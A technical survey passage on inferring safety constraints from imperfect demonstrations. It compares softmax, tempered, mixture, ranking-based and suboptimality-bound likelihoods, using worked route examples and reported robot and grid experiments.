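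Learning the model of behaviour from the same data is not a general solution. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a reward and a model of behaviour from one data set. Fixing the reward removes one unknown, but constraint inference adds another, the constraint. If the learner can adopt any model of behaviour, it can explain five trips through y by a ban on x or by a demonstrator who never chooses x. To distinguish the two, it needs outside information, such as recordings from a task with no hidden constraints.

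### Repairs and their costs

A simple repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C)^η P(C)

Statisticians call this a tempered likelihood. N demonstrations then count as ηN. With η = 1/5, five trips through y give the same factor, 3.59, as one trip without tempering. Shah and colleagues' program similarly divides the log-likelihood by the number of trajectories before comparing it with a threshold, which amounts to setting η = 1/N.

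Tempering and lowering β can have opposite effects. After five trips through y, lowering β to 0.1 raises the factor for a ban on the unattractive cell z from 1.07 to 4.5, whereas tempering with η = 1/5 reduces it to 1.01. Tempering weakens all the evidence without changing which constraint set has the highest likelihood, so it slows a false conclusion caused by a wrong reward but doesn't reverse it. It also doesn't help with slips, because a likelihood of zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

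A mixture can discount repeated trips more selectively. The table gives the factor for a ban on x when every trip goes through y:

| Likelihood | Five trips | Twenty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trips | 596 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Tempered, η = 1/5 | 3.6 | 166 |
| 10% chance of habit | 29 | 16 |
| Half of drivers dislike x, one driver | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Half of drivers dislike x, a new driver each trip | 10 | 10,000 |

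The last two rows show the advantage of mixtures. Under a mixture, evidence accumulates across people but hardly at all across demonstrations from the same person, whereas tempering treats both cases alike unless the learner changes η. However, a mixture requires the learner to specify the types and calculate a partition function for each one under every constraint set.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) change the choice model itself. *LESS is More* addresses the problem of similar options, which gave a factor of 11 when a demonstrator passed up a state with ten equally good paths. In their model, adding similar options to one side doesn't drastically reduce the probability of the option on the other. They tested it on people's demonstrations for a robot arm.

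A simple version of this idea divides each path's weight by the number of paths that resemble it. The ten paths then have a combined weight of 1, and the factor favoring a ban on them falls from 11 to 2. The corridor beside an open floor also gives a factor of 2, however finely the learner divides the floor. But the learner now needs a measure of similarity, and it discards evidence if it groups distinct options.

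Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that a demonstrator can be careful in some states and careless in others. This can represent someone who chooses poorly at one confusing junction, but not someone who systematically prefers the worse road, because β(s) never makes that road more probable than the better one. The learner can also mistake a real ban for carelessness, since a low β at the junction makes detours there less surprising.

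Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, allow for systematic error by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of separate trajectories. The same policy produces all of a person's choices, so someone who has made an unusual choice once is likely to make it again. The model starts with a distribution over policies and updates it using the person's observed actions. In the paper's tests, it performed as well as models trained to imitate people, both at predicting human behaviour and at supporting collaboration with people, and it used far less data.

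In constraint inference, a learner using such a model would attribute repeated detours partly to the individual. It would have to calculate a distribution over policies for every candidate constraint set, which takes a lot of computation. It would also need recordings of more people to detect a real ban, because it could explain any one person's avoidance of x as a quirk.

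## Likelihoods from rankings and from bounds on suboptimality

A learner can also avoid modelling how the demonstrator produces a trajectory. It can ask a person to rank finished demonstrations and model the ranking instead. Or it can assume only that each demonstration is close enough to the best permitted behaviour, and discard every constraint set that contradicts this assumption.

### Modelling the judge

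In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers trajectory i to trajectory j is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(βR_i) / (exp(βR_i) + exp(βR_j))

R_i is the reward of trajectory i, including any penalties for entering constrained states. The formula models the judge's choice between two trajectories as a softmax, so β describes how reliably the judge prefers the better one. At β = 1, the judge picks a trajectory whose reward is one unit higher 73% of the time. The demonstrator's skill doesn't enter the formula, which takes the trajectories as given and assigns a probability only to their order. Clumsy or even deliberately bad demonstrations are useful, provided the judge recognises them as bad.

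In the three-route example, suppose the judge prefers a trip through y to a trip through x. With no constraint and β = 1, this preference has probability 0.27, because x has the higher nominal reward. With a penalty of 10 on x, the probability is above 0.999, so the Bayes factor in favour of the penalty is 3.7. Under the trajectory-level likelihood, a single trip through y gave almost the same factor, 3.59, for a ban on x, because the demonstrator had not gone through x. A ranking can provide evidence about the penalty only if a recorded trip goes through x, because the penalty does not appear in the likelihood when every trip goes through y.

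A ranking likelihood also takes much less computation. The trajectory-level likelihood requires Z(C), a sum over all feasible trajectories, for every constraint set the learner considers. In a large environment, this usually means training a new policy for each set. The Bradley–Terry denominator has only two terms, so the learner can score a new hypothesis by adding up the rewards along the recorded trajectories with the new penalties.

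### Groups and margins

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) build a posterior on this model in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. They describe each state by a list of features, and the reward weight of a feature is

nominal weight + c × penalty weight

The learner is given the nominal weight and infers the other two numbers. The indicator c is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't, so the learner can infer that a feature has no penalty rather than a small one.

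Because demonstrations differ in length, Papadimitriou and Brown use the average reward per step as R_i, which can erase part of the nominal reward. If every step has a reward of −1 and the three routes take 4, 5 and 8 steps, all three average −1 per step, so x no longer scores higher than y. A preference for y over x then favors a penalty of 10 on x by a factor of only 1.85, and even an infinite penalty by a factor of only 2.

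Comparing every pair of demonstrations would be tedious, so the person sorts them into groups from best to worst. The learner treats each demonstration as preferred to every one in a worse group. With three groups of 60, this turns 180 sorting decisions into 10,800 comparisons. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of these comparisons as if they were independent, which can make the posterior far too concentrated. If the person puts ten trips through y in the good group and ten through x in the bad group, the 100 comparisons give a factor of about 10⁵⁷ (using total rewards), even if the person had a single reason for the sorting.

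The Bradley–Terry model also ignores how much better one group is than another. To include this, Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin m from the preferred side:

P(i ≻ j) = exp(βR_i − m) / (exp(βR_i − m) + exp(βR_j))

With a margin of m, the formula gives a preference a probability above one half only if the preferred trajectory is better by more than m/β. One preference for y over x is only 1.14 times as likely under a penalty of 10 on x as under a penalty of 3 when there is no margin, but 3.7 times as likely when m = 3. Larger margins therefore push the learner towards larger penalties.

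The person states only the ratio between gaps, for example that the second gap is four times the first. The program tries several sets of margins, infers the constraints for each, and keeps the margins that bring the gaps between the groups' average rewards closest to the stated ratio. This tuning happens outside Bayes' rule. The margin formula also isn't quite a model of a judge. If two trajectories have equal rewards and m = 2.9, the formula gives each order a probability of 0.05, although one of them must occur. The posterior's most probable constraints may still be good, but we shouldn't read its probabilities literally.

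### Tests of the ranking method

Papadimitriou and Brown tested their method in four simulated environments, with demonstrations from trained agents. In the point-mass test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, with a penalty of 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The learner received 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad). Averaged over five runs, it correctly identified the two constrained features and inferred weights close to the true ones. An otherwise similar method without indicators also penalized features that had no true penalty. The inferred weights improved significantly after the program tuned the margins to match a statement that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

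The Fetch-Reach test used a robot arm, with penalties of 20 and 100 for two regions. This time the two gaps were about equal, despite the fivefold difference in penalties. Margins compare whole trajectories, so they also depend on how long the arm stays in each region. On their project page, Papadimitriou and Brown show that the arm moved more safely with the inferred weights than with those from the simpler method. In both tests, the stated ratios agreed with the true rewards, which the researchers knew, but a person might give much less accurate ratios.

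In the other two tests, the learner also had to find where a constraint began. The HalfCheetah robot lost 50 units of reward at each step beyond position 8, and the four-legged Ant robot lost 100 beyond position 10. The ranking method received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations. The baseline, Gaurav and colleagues' method for soft constraints, received 200 good demonstrations, some of which contained violations.

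| | Ranking method | Gaurav and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in position, HalfCheetah | 0.073 | 69.74 |
| Squared error in position, Ant | 0.20 | 103.37 |
| Running time, HalfCheetah | 3,298 seconds | 20,650 seconds |
| Running time, Ant | 3,165 seconds | 22,703 seconds |

The older method tended to place the constraint near the robot's starting point. But the ranking method had much more helpful data, since someone had already separated the violating trajectories from the safe ones. The constraint was a single boundary on one axis, so those labels nearly determined its location. The paper calls the time saving an order of magnitude, though its figures show a factor of six or seven.

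The error for HalfCheetah was 0.13 with 50 demonstrations per group, but 50.68 with only 20, with a standard deviation of 98.68. One failed run out of five could produce an error and standard deviation this large. None of the tests checked whether the posterior's uncertainty was accurate, because the program reported only the most probable constraints.

The method needs a known nominal reward to separate what is unsafe from what is merely inefficient. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises this requirement on the grounds that real preferences mix several objectives that nobody has separated in advance. If the judge prefers y because x is noisy, the learner will infer a penalty on x. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) asks people to label each trajectory as safe or unsafe, in addition to making pairwise comparisons.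 These labels would help in this example, because a judge could prefer y and still mark x as safe.

### Better trajectories must be unsafe

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) infers constraints without bad demonstrations or a judge. It assumes the demonstrator is optimal and would have taken any allowed trajectory that better met its objective, so every better trajectory must be unsafe. One example is a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, which has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of these sets, and adding the better trajectories leaves 3. No task on this grid can separate the last three, because no better trajectory passes through just one of the two uncertain cells.

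When a long trajectory is unsafe, any of the many cells it crosses could be the reason, so the program also changes short stretches of a demonstration and keeps the rest. If moving a single point lowers the cost, the new point must be unsafe. Even so, a learner that assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe set can prove only the set's outer layer unsafe, to the depth that can be travelled in one time step. A trajectory that goes deeper also passes through this layer, which could account for the violation. The learner gains no information from straight stretches of a shortest path, because no alternative has a lower cost.

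In 2020, Chou and colleagues introduced an all-or-nothing likelihood that keeps only the constraints that make the demonstrations locally optimal. If the learner takes local optimality to mean that y is the best permitted route, one trip through y proves that x is off limits. The softmax models approach the same conclusion as β grows.

Two differences remain even at very large β. If two permitted routes are equally good, a softmax demonstrator uses each half the time, so every trip along one doubles the odds of a ban on the other. The all-or-nothing likelihood is the same under both hypotheses, however many trips there are. The second difference is that local optimality requires only that no small change would improve the trajectory. If x and y are on opposite sides of a building, a trip through y can be locally optimal while x is open, so the learner has no evidence that x is banned.

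### Loosening the assumption

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, so Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration to cost up to (1 + δ) times the optimum. A demonstration then implies that another trajectory is unsafe only if that trajectory costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the three-route example, the route through x costs 4, the route through y costs 5 and the third costs 8. If the demonstrator goes through y, δ = 0.1 puts the cut-off at 4.55, so x must be off limits. At δ = 0.25 the cut-off is 4, so the trip is no evidence that x is off limits.

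| Assumption about the demonstrator | Probability that x is off limits after one trip through y | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.985 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.94 | nearly 1 |
| Always takes the best permitted route | 1 | 1 |
| Cost at most 10% above the best | 1 | 1 |
| Cost at most 25% above the best | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a bound on suboptimality, repeating a demonstration adds no evidence. The learner therefore doesn't treat a habit as independent evidence, but it also doesn't become more likely to infer a constraint when the demonstrator consistently takes a detour within the bound.

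Chou and colleagues also propose treating trajectories between the cut-off and the demonstration's cost as unsafe with some probability. They tested this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated trajectories with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and decreased the probability linearly to zero at 100%. The learned map had the highest error of their grid experiments, as they expected, because some of these labels were wrong.

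### Planning with the remaining constraints

The all-or-nothing likelihood often leaves infinitely many possible constraints. The 2020 planner described earlier keeps ruling them out after it has chosen a route, updating its belief with what the robot senses as it moves. It changes course if the current plan no longer looks good, and it can also compute backup plans in advance for places where the first plan might fail.

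In one simulation, a drone carried a load of unknown weight around an obstacle of partly unknown size, after a single demonstration. The planner averaged 0.54 violations over constraints drawn from the belief, compared with 1.30 for a planner that tried to satisfy as many sampled constraints as it could and 9.10 for one that avoided only states known to be unsafe. Under the belief, the first planner's plan had a 69.10% chance of causing no violation, and 69.05% of 500,000 simulated trials had none. The true constraints in these trials were drawn from that same belief, so the match shows that the planner's calculations are right when the belief is right.

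A second drone had to cross a maze after five demonstrations. The planner, which accepted a small risk of having to turn back, had an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for one that entered only guaranteed-safe space and 5.51 for one that assumed unknown space was free.

A demonstration that never touches the constraint boundary gives little information about where the boundary lies. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) therefore lets the learner choose the start and goal. The program samples plausible constraints, finds a boundary point where the belief is most uncertain, and picks a task whose best path should touch that point. In simulations and on a real robot arm, tasks chosen this way located constraints more accurately than random tasks did.

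### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, applies bounds to several demonstrators at once, but it infers rewards rather than constraints. Each demonstrator k comes with a number ε_k, the most reward that demonstrator could be losing compared with the optimum. The learner keeps every reward function r for which

best achievable reward under r − demonstrator k's reward under r ≤ ε_k, for every k

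Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set and may shrink it. The paper proves that the set can approach the set of rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' weaknesses rule out the wrong rewards.

Its main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. The truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy learner improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the average behaviour of demonstrators who each missed most of the portals. That learner used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so a better choice of β might have narrowed the gap. Rankings wouldn't have helped much, since the demonstrators were about equally good and differed only in what they knew.

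A constraint learner could use the same idea with a fixed nominal reward. Suppose a demonstrator splits trips evenly between y and z, for an average of −6.5. If x were open, the best average would be −4, so the demonstrator's loss would be 2.5. If that loss is known to be at most 2, x must be off limits, even though this demonstrator is far from optimal. A bound of 3 would not settle whether x is open.

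### When a demonstration is worse than assumed

| Approach | What it asks for | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Nominal reward, sorted good and bad demonstrations, sometimes margins | Posterior over constraints and penalties | Misses a violation that good and bad demonstrations share |
| Bounds with a known reward | Nominal reward, a model of the system's motion, a limit on suboptimality | Prior restricted to the consistent constraints | False bans, or no consistent constraint |
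| Bounds with an unknown reward | A limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality | A set of rewards | Excludes the true reward |

Suppose nothing is forbidden and the demonstrator takes y, which costs 25% more than x. A learner that assumes the demonstrator's choices cost at most 10% more than the optimum becomes certain after this one trip that x is forbidden. If the demonstrator later takes x, no constraint set fits both trips, which shows that an assumption was wrong. Chou and colleagues use such a contradiction in a robot-arm test. When the arm hit an unexpected box, no single box-shaped obstacle could explain all the data, so the program added a second one to its model.

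The learner can also allow exceptions, by leaving some trajectories that score better than the demonstrations unexplained by any constraint. Chou and colleagues did this when people guided a simulated arm in virtual reality. Without an exact bound on how suboptimal the demonstrations were, the program initially marked too much of the arm's range of rotation as unsafe. The fifth demonstration used some of those angles and removed much of the error.

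Zhang and colleagues found a similar error without human demonstrators. Their guarantee that trajectories better than the expert's are unsafe requires a globally optimal expert, which they expected to be only approximately true. When they knew the form of the constraint, their method estimated HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98, very close to the true −3. For the four-legged robot, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well, it estimated the same boundary at −2.05, forbidding almost a unit of permitted space.

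Rankings are less sensitive to a single bad demonstration. If someone mistakenly puts one trip through x in the good group, the learner compares it with the bad trips through x. Both trips in each comparison incur the same penalty, so the comparison has a probability of one half whatever the penalty is, and the evidence from the other trips is unaffected. But if all the supposedly good trips go through x, the penalty cancels in every comparison and the learner finds no evidence of a real constraint.
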